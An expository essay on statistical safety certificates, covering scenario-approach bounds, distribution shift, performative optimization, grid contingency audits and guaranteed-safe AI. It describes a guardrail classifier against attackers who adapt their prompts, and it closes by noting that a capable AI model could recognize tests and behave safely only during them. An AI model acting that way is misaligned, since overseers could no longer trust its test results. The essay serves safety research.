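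Here a scenario is a whole task. The policy violates a scenario if its average performance in that task is below a threshold B, for example if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of attempts. The developer cannot observe this average and has to estimate it from rollouts, which are complete runs of the policy in the task. The certificate must therefore allow for the possibility that the sampled tasks are easier than usual, and that the policy performs better in the rollouts than it does on average.

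Treating all the rollouts as independent scenarios can make the bound on the failure probability far too low. Suppose a policy always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the others, and it is tested with 1,000 rollouts on each of 200 independently sampled tasks. With probability 13%, the sample includes none of the bad tasks, and all 200,000 rollouts succeed. Treating those rollouts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.0023% at 99% confidence, although the true failure probability is 1%. Treating only the 200 tasks as independent gives a valid bound of 2.3%.

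Schnitzer and colleagues keep the two layers separate.

1. In each of the N tasks, use the rollouts to compute a lower limit on the policy's average performance. Each limit is wrong with probability at most γ.
2. Count the k tasks whose lower limit is below B. These are the discarded tasks.
3. Choose a number j of wrong limits to allow for, and solve for ε in

Pr{more than j wrong limits among N − k} + Pr{at most k + j bad tasks among N} = β/(N + 1).

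Both counts are binomial, with probability γ for a wrong limit and ε for a bad task. Dividing β by N + 1 lets the developer try every j and keep the lowest ε. The developer can also safely read k from the results instead of choosing it in advance, because the policy and B are already fixed.

The number of rollouts determines how high B can be. With γ = 0.01%, a policy that succeeds in 950 of 1,000 rollouts gets a lower limit of about 92%, and even one that succeeds in all of them gets only 99.1%. More rollouts raise these limits, but reducing the uncertainty about which tasks the policy will meet requires sampling more tasks.

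The proof has a small gap. It assumes that the limit for each task kept is wrong with probability at most γ. But these tasks were kept because their limits were high, which makes a wrong limit more likely among them. Counting possible errors among all N tasks closes the gap and changes very little when γ is 0.01%.

A threshold fixed in advance also allows a simpler and tighter bound. Each sampled task independently gets a lower limit below B with probability at least (1 − γ) times the true risk. The fresh-test bound for k failures in N trials, divided by (1 − γ), therefore bounds the true risk from above. The table shows the lowest ε that each method can certify, which is reached when every task passes. It uses the sample sizes from the experiments by Schnitzer and colleagues, with γ = 0.01% and β = 0.01.

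| Tasks | Rollouts per task | Published theorem | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 20.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 300 | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 7.1% | 2.3% |

A developer who wants to choose B after seeing the results can use the wider bound. At most two of the 200 lower limits are wrong, except with a probability of about one in a million. Dividing β among the possible numbers of bad tasks then makes the bound hold for every threshold at once. With no discarded tasks, the certified ε is again 7.1%.

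Schnitzer and colleagues tested their certificates on a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots and a navigation problem with written instructions. They repeated the sampling ten times for each setting and compared the average certificates with measurements from 10 million trajectories per environment. The certified share of good tasks was below the measured share in every case. The certificate from 200 tasks can't exceed 92.9% even if the policy performs well in every task, so Schnitzer and colleagues are being generous when they describe the certificates as particularly tight where the policy is most reliable.

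An earlier method by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) estimates an interval for the probability of each transition between states and uses the worst case within those intervals. It applies only when all tasks share the same known, finite set of states and transitions. With the same numbers of tasks and rollouts, the 2026 method gave tighter certificates on the original bridge problem. On a larger grid, the 2025 method's certificates became much looser because it must divide its confidence among more transitions. Those from the 2026 method stayed about as close to the measurements as before.

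For tasks without a time limit, the newer method requires that performance measured in a finite rollout never overstate performance over the whole task. A goal such as eventually reaching a target meets this requirement, but never crashing does not, because a crash can always come after the rollout ends. The developer therefore has to certify safety over a fixed period.

If each task allows only one rollout, the developer learns much less about reliability within tasks. Wu and colleagues face this problem with systems whose next state depends on the current state and a random disturbance. One of their methods samples a single disturbance per state, bounds the joint probability of failure, and then applies Markov's inequality. For 200 tasks with one successful rollout each, this gives 99% confidence that at most 23% of tasks have a failure rate above 10%. With 1,000 successful rollouts per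 task, at most 2.3% of tasks have a failure rate above 1%.

### What stronger optimization changes

With Pick-to-Learn, fitting more of the sample's peculiarities weakens the certificate by raising ε. If the designer demands a lower error in every scenario, the loop usually has to add more difficult scenarios to its list. When the list grows from 600 to 6,000 of 60,000 scenarios, the certified ε rises from 1.3% to 10.9%. A stronger learner, such as a network that has already learned useful features from other data, may reach the error threshold with a shorter list, and the lower ε is then valid.

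The bound does not account for any use of the scenarios outside the loop. Suppose the designer first trains a network on all 60,000 scenarios until it makes no errors, then uses it as the initial model. The loop stops immediately with an empty list. For s = 0 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives ε = 0.044%, even if the network has memorized the sample and fails in most new scenarios. Choosing the architecture, the learning rate or the error threshold from results on the same scenarios has a similar but usually milder effect. So does training the frozen layers of a certificate function on the states that later determine its last layer.

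Even a short search matters unless β is tiny. With the β = 0.01 that Schnitzer and colleagues use, testing 20 policies on the same tasks and keeping the best raises the bound on the certificate's failure probability from 1% to 20%. Confidence can also fall when a certificate has several stages. Wu and colleagues criticize an earlier method for giving the full β to each of several inferences, because the chance that at least one is wrong can then exceed β.

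An auditor can rerun Pick-to-Learn on the final list, check that it produces the same network, and then check the errors on the remaining scenarios. This confirms the length of the list, but not how the designer obtained the initial model and the settings. The auditor also needs either records of the data used to obtain them or a fresh sample. If the memorizing network fails in 10% of new scenarios, a fresh test on 1,000 will produce about 100 failures, whereas fewer than one would be expected if its certificate were correct.

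## Certifying a design that changes the situations it will meet

Every bound so far assumes that the situations met in deployment follow P, the distribution that produced the scenarios. Their actual distribution may differ from P because P comes from a poor simulator, the world has changed since the data were recorded, or people and machines react to the design.

### The total variation correction

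Let Q be the deployment distribution. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. "The decision x breaks its constraint" is one such event, so if the distance is at most τ, the risk of x is at most τ higher under Q than under P. A certificate for ε then guarantees a risk of at most ε + τ in deployment, with the same confidence. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same additive loss for a conformal guarantee.

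The correction holds for every decision at once, so it holds for the one the optimizer chooses. The risk can rise by nearly the full correction when failures are concentrated in scenarios that become more common. The driving controller tuned on 2,000 drives failed in every sampled drive with a pedestrian and in 1.5% of the others. If these are its true failure rates and pedestrians appear in 10% of future drives instead of 3%, then τ is 7 percentage points and the risk rises by 6.9 points, from 4.5% to 11.4%. This is above the certified limit of 9.8% but below the corrected limit of 16.8%.

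The scenarios alone contain no information about τ, but a designer who also has some real situations can find a lower bound. If a situation is equally likely to come from P or Q, no method can identify its source correctly with probability greater than (1 + τ)/2. A classifier that is right in 60% of cases therefore implies that τ is at least 20%. Simulated situations may be easy to recognize for harmless reasons, such as image texture. In that case τ is close to 100% and the correction is useless, even if the risk hardly changes.

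If the design is fixed, it is enough to compare its simulated and real costs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) bounds a robot's performance from simulated runs and corrects for the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares how often simulated and real costs exceed each level. The correction is pessimistic when the shift from simulation to reality favours the robot. The distance is specific to one controller, so a designer who changes the controller has to establish it again.

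Some assumed link between P and Q is unavoidable. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which applies scenario theory to electric vehicles used as energy storage, calls provable guarantees extremely challenging without one. It links the two distributions through the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. One response is to use distributionally robust constraints. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) explains that these require the decision to satisfy the chance constraint under every distribution in a chosen set. They give no guarantee if Q lies outside that set.

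### How an optimizer finds the simulator's errors

Optimizing a design on a simulator can bias it toward failing where the simulator is wrong, because the objective does not penalize failures that the simulator cannot produce. Without that optimization, there is no particular reason to expect the design's failures to fall there.

Suppose that 2% of real drives include a cyclist who requires a speed below 30 km/h, and that the simulator is accurate except that it never generates cyclists. Then τ is 2%. A cautious controller that drives at 25 km/h still handles the drives with cyclists. But the optimizer gains nothing by keeping the speed below 50 km/h, so its controller fails in all of them. If its simulated risk is 9.8%, its real risk is 0.98 × 9.8% + 2%, or 11.6%, close to the maximum of 11.8% that the correction allows. The optimizer doesn't need to use any discards on cyclists, because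 no sampled scenario contains one.

The simulator may understate the risk of one design by τ and overstate that of another by τ, so the difference between them can be wrong by 2τ, twice the error for a single design. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on a learning architecture with memory, proves this for any bounded loss and notes that more simulated samples cannot remove the error. With τ = 2%, a design that looks 3 percentage points safer than another may be 1 point riskier. A search over thousands of designs tends to select those whose risk the simulator understates, and fresh tests in the same simulator do not help because they repeat its errors.

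### When the decision shapes the distribution

The distribution of scenarios can also depend on the decision. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to having them on the road. A safety record from the first months would then reflect driving behavior that has since changed.

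*Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, March 2026) extends the scenario approach to this case. Zhu and Han write P_x for the distribution that arises when decision x is in force. Let V_x(y) be the probability that a decision y breaks its constraint under P_x. The relevant risk in deployment is V_y(y), the probability that y breaks its constraint in the situations y itself brings about.

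In the finite-sample theorem, the designer keeps x in force, draws N scenarios from P_x, and computes a new decision y that satisfies all of them. Since x was fixed before the draw, the basic bound applies and gives V_x(y) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β. But once y replaces x, the situations come from P_y, which this bound does not cover.

A further assumption, which Zhu and Han use to prove convergence, closes the gap. For any fixed decision, replacing P_x with P_x′ changes the probability of a violation by at most L_P‖x − x′‖, where L_P is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two decisions. Setting x′ = y gives

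V_y(y) ≤ V_x(y) + L_P‖y − x‖ ≤ ε + L_P‖y − x‖.

This is the total variation correction with τ = L_P‖y − x‖, except that L_P only has to hold for violations, not every event. Because τ grows with ‖y − x‖, most of the certificate survives a small redesign, but it can be lost in a large one.

The flood barrier example shows that the gap can occur. Suppose the barrier confines the river, so each metre of height raises floods by 25 cm. With a barrier x metres high, the highest water level is uniformly distributed between x/4 and 1 + x/4 metres. The designer accepts a risk of 20%. For simplicity, assume the designer knows the current distribution exactly.

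| Barrier in force | New barrier | Risk under the old distribution | Risk once the new barrier stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 20% | 21.3% |
| 1.05 | 1.0625 | 20% | 20.3% |

In this example L_P is 0.25, and the inequality above holds with equality in every row. The first barrier has twice the permitted risk, although its certificate under the old distribution is correct.

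### Repeated resampling

Zhu and Han repeat the procedure as in the table. After each redesign, the designer implements the new decision, collects new scenarios and solves the program again. They aim for a performative solution, their term for a decision that has the lowest cost among all decisions whose risk is at most ε under the distribution it creates. For the barrier, this is a height of 0.8/0.75, or about 1.067.

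The proof that a performative solution exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires, among other things, that the set of best responses to each distribution be convex. The proof does not show that this condition holds, and it can fail under chance constraints. It holds automatically if each distribution has only one best response, as the convergence results assume.

Convergence requires a contraction, which means that the distance between the best responses to any two decisions must be at most K times the distance between the decisions themselves, for some constant K < 1. The distance to the performative solution then shrinks by at least this factor in every round. For the barrier, K is 0.25. If each extra metre of barrier made floods at least a metre higher, K would be at least 1 and no barrier would be high enough.

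In general, K grows when situations react strongly to the decision or the constraint is steep, and falls when the cost is strongly curved or the constraint leaves slack. Zhu and Han give no formula for K that a designer could evaluate. Their argument that K is finite is also incomplete. It bounds the difference in cost between two best responses, but strong curvature turns this only into a bound on the square of the distance between them. A designer should therefore treat K < 1 as an assumption about the environment.

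Zhu and Han let the number of sampled scenarios grow logarithmically with the number of rounds and prove that the decisions converge to the performative solution with probability one. The proof assumes that the sampled solution approaches the exact optimum at risk ε as the sample grows. This assumption is doubtful because their program enforces every sampled scenario. As the first section showed for the barrier, enforcing more scenarios pushes the decision towards satisfying all possible situations. With large samples, the repeatedly redesigned barrier would settle near a height of 1/0.75, or 1.33, instead of 1.067. Its risk would be close to zero, so it would be safe, but it would not be the solution that the theorem describes.

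Discarding scenarios largely fixes this. If the designer draws 552 scenarios in each round and discards the 93 largest, the barrier settles at an average height of about 1.11. The general theorem applies to each round because the decision in force is fixed before the scenarios are drawn. To reach 1.067, the discarded share would have to approach 20% as the sample grows.

The designer still needs a certificate for the final decision. The inequality provides one if the designer knows L_P, but the designer can't estimate L_P from scenarios collected under a single decision. A new test on situations collected after the final decision takes effect doesn't require L_P. However, the design must then operate before it is certified, and a test in the first weeks misses reactions that take years.

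### A guardrail for a language model

Zhu and Han illustrate the method with a guardrail that should block malicious prompts before they reach a language model and let harmless ones through. The guardrail is a linear classifier that works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. Each sampled prompt adds the constraint that it must lie on the correct side of the classifier's boundary with a margin of at least 1, and the optimizer minimizes half the squared length of the weight vector.

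In each round, simulated attackers adapt their prompts to the current guardrail, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the original prompt. The designer then samples the new prompts and refits the guardrail. Zhu and Han report that, in their plots, the malicious prompts shift visibly in the first rounds before both the weights and the prompts settle. They do not report a violation rate, so the experiment illustrates convergence but does not test the certificate.

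The formula for the attackers also seems to have the wrong sign. As printed, attackers maximize the margin the guardrail needs, which makes their prompts easier to classify correctly. With the opposite sign, they would reduce the margin and make the designer's problem harder. It is unclear which version the simulation used.

Each number in the embedding adds a decision variable, which increases the number of prompts required. With an embedding of 768 numbers, ε = 10% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the basic bound requires about 9,500 prompts per round, while the experiment deliberately starts with small samples. If no linear boundary separates the sampled prompts, the program has no solution, and the designer would have to discard prompts or penalize violations.

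The Lipschitz assumption is harder to justify when the scenarios come from attackers than when they come from a river. Suppose attackers have two methods and all use whichever works better. A tiny change to the guardrail can then make every attacker switch, so the distribution jumps and no finite L_P exists. The assumption is more plausible when many people respond gradually and independently.

### A fresh audit for a power grid

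Two other studies from 2026 measured what is lost by making a repair when deployment differs from the calibration data. Both certify a threshold with the same exact binomial bound as a fresh test, and neither solves a scenario program.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) is about power grids. Grid operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. A full simulation of each outage would show this, but it takes too long to repeat after every control decision. They therefore use a fast linear estimate to give each outage a danger score, and skip the full simulation when the score is below a threshold.

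A threshold calibrated on past operation is reliable only while outages with a given score are as likely to be dangerous as before. To break this condition, Manoharan replaced the controller of a standard 300-node test network. The old policy spread generation proportionally, while the new one minimized generation cost and ignored outages. With the same loads, the share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. The operator allows at most 15% of the skipped outages to be dangerous.

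| Threshold | Dangerous share of skipped, unchecked outages | Share of outages simulated in full |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated under the old controller | 16.6% | 54% |
| Set by a fresh audit under the new controller | 4.3% | 84% |

The fresh audit simulates a random sample of the current outages. It then tests possible thresholds, starting with the strictest, and accepts each one until the upper confidence limit on the dangerous share below a threshold exceeds 15%. In this test the repair reduced the saving in simulations from 46% to 16%.

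The old threshold exceeded the budget only slightly here. It did much worse on a network with 1,354 nodes, where 67.1% of the outages it skipped were dangerous. (That table's caption attributes the shift to a controller, but according to the text, Manoharan scaled up the loads.) The linear estimate had missed nearly all the overloads, so even a threshold that adapted to observed outcomes could not bring the dangerous share below about 50%. The audit reduced that share to 1.1% and simulated 47% of the outages.

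The audit remains valid under any shift because it doesn't rely on any assumption about where the outages come from. The list of possible outages at the current operating point is complete, and the only randomness is in the auditor's choice of which to simulate. This works only if someone can list the current cases and check any of them before acting, so it wouldn't work for a carmaker, which can't list the situations its cars will meet tomorrow.

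The guarantee is also much weaker than a typical scenario certificate. Its confidence is 90% for each control decision, so up to one decision in ten could exceed the budget. At that confidence, an audit that finds no dangerous outages must check at least 15 outages below the threshold. With β = 10⁻¹⁰ it would have to check 142, more than half of the roughly 268 outages that Manoharan monitors at each operating point of the 300-node network. The 15% limit also applies to the whole skipped group, including the audited outages. If the audit covers a fifth of that group, the limit for the unchecked outages is 18.8%.

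### Reweighting and new labels

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies selective predictors, which answer only when they appear reliable and otherwise pass the case on. One of its datasets, CLINC, contains user requests that a model must sort by intent. Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the known intents, make up 6.25% of the calibration pool but 18.18% of the official test data.

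If nothing else changes, τ is 11.9 percentage points, so the probability that the model answers and is wrong can rise by at most that much. The error rate among answered requests can rise by more, because the model answers only some requests.

Priye and colleagues tested the repairs in a separate controlled experiment, in which they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. With the old thresholds, only 75.3% of the answers were correct, below the study's usual target of 90%. In another test, they left the requests unchanged but turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors.

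| Change | Repair | Correct among answered requests | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with known shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Correct answers become wrong, 5% severity | New labels from deployment | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers become wrong, 10% severity | New labels from deployment | No certificate | 0% |

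Reweighting changes the calibration data so that each kind of request appears as often as in deployment. When the deployment shares are known, it does this by randomly rejecting examples. A scenario designer could do the same, but the sample would shrink quickly. To raise the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30%, a designer with 2,000 scenarios would keep all 125 that are out of scope and only 292 of the others. At β = 10⁻¹⁰, a fresh test without failures would then certify a failure probability of at most 5.4%, instead of 1.1% with all 2,000.

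Reweighting cannot correct a shift in which the requests look the same and only the correctness of the answers has changed. Correcting it requires new labels. Waiting for a monitor to raise an alarm is risky. The monitor in this study labelled 5% of the traffic and detected a shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

### A role in guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide quantitative safety guarantees instead of relying on tests alone. Their framework, guaranteed-safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model.

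A scenario certificate could serve as the verifier. The world model would supply P, the specification would supply the constraint and ε, and the theorem would bound the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which provides a proof short enough for people to check. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, as a scenario certificate does except with probability β.

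The main obstacle is certifying very small risks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a vehicle that has driven a million miles safely probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. If each mile counts as an independent scenario, that record supports the claim with only 63% confidence. With β = 10⁻¹⁰, the same record certifies a rate of at most 23 failures per million miles, and certifying at most one per million takes 23 million miles without a failure. A formal proof, by contrast, can show that the probability of failure is zero within the model.

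Errors in the world model also carry over to the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most e in each of n steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90.5% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. For a scenario certificate, 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ replaces τ, so a certified risk of 9.8% over 100 steps becomes 19.3% at the same e.

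The framework requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter for the specification, including effects on the environment. A certificate based only on recorded scenarios does not meet this requirement, because the records do not show how people will react to the new design. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume the distribution will shift, since powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

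They recommend that verifiers account for uncertainty about the model, for example by using several models. The scenario approach can do this by drawing a separate sample and issuing a separate certificate for each candidate model, as it does for separate classes of situation. The largest certified ε is then a valid bound if any one of the models is correct, or if reality is a mixture of them. The bound does not cover a reaction that all the models omit.

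Errors in the specification are just as serious. Formal specifications often use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the clearance between a car and a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. The certificate would still be correct about the proxy. A stronger optimizer therefore needs a more accurate specification, which drawing more scenarios does not provide.

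Building good models and specifications remains difficult. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally guaranteed world models as a research priority but describes them as challenging to construct. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) sets out the current plan of a British government research programme on mathematical safety guarantees. She expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit these carefully. The programme also aims to check during operation whether observations still fit the world model. She thinks a timely international agreement to deploy AI only through verified gatekeepers is less likely now than when the programme began.

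Restricting what a system can do makes its world model easier to build. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the framework to AI agents that act through software tools. Its method checks a proof before each requested operation runs, and needs a model of what the tools can change but not of the agent's reasoning. Its assumptions must still cover every relevant outside change that happens while the agent is working.

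Testing has a further weakness when the design is a capable AI model. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a model could recognize features found only in tests and behave safely only when they are present. Its failure rate in tests would then be little evidence of how it behaves in deployment.
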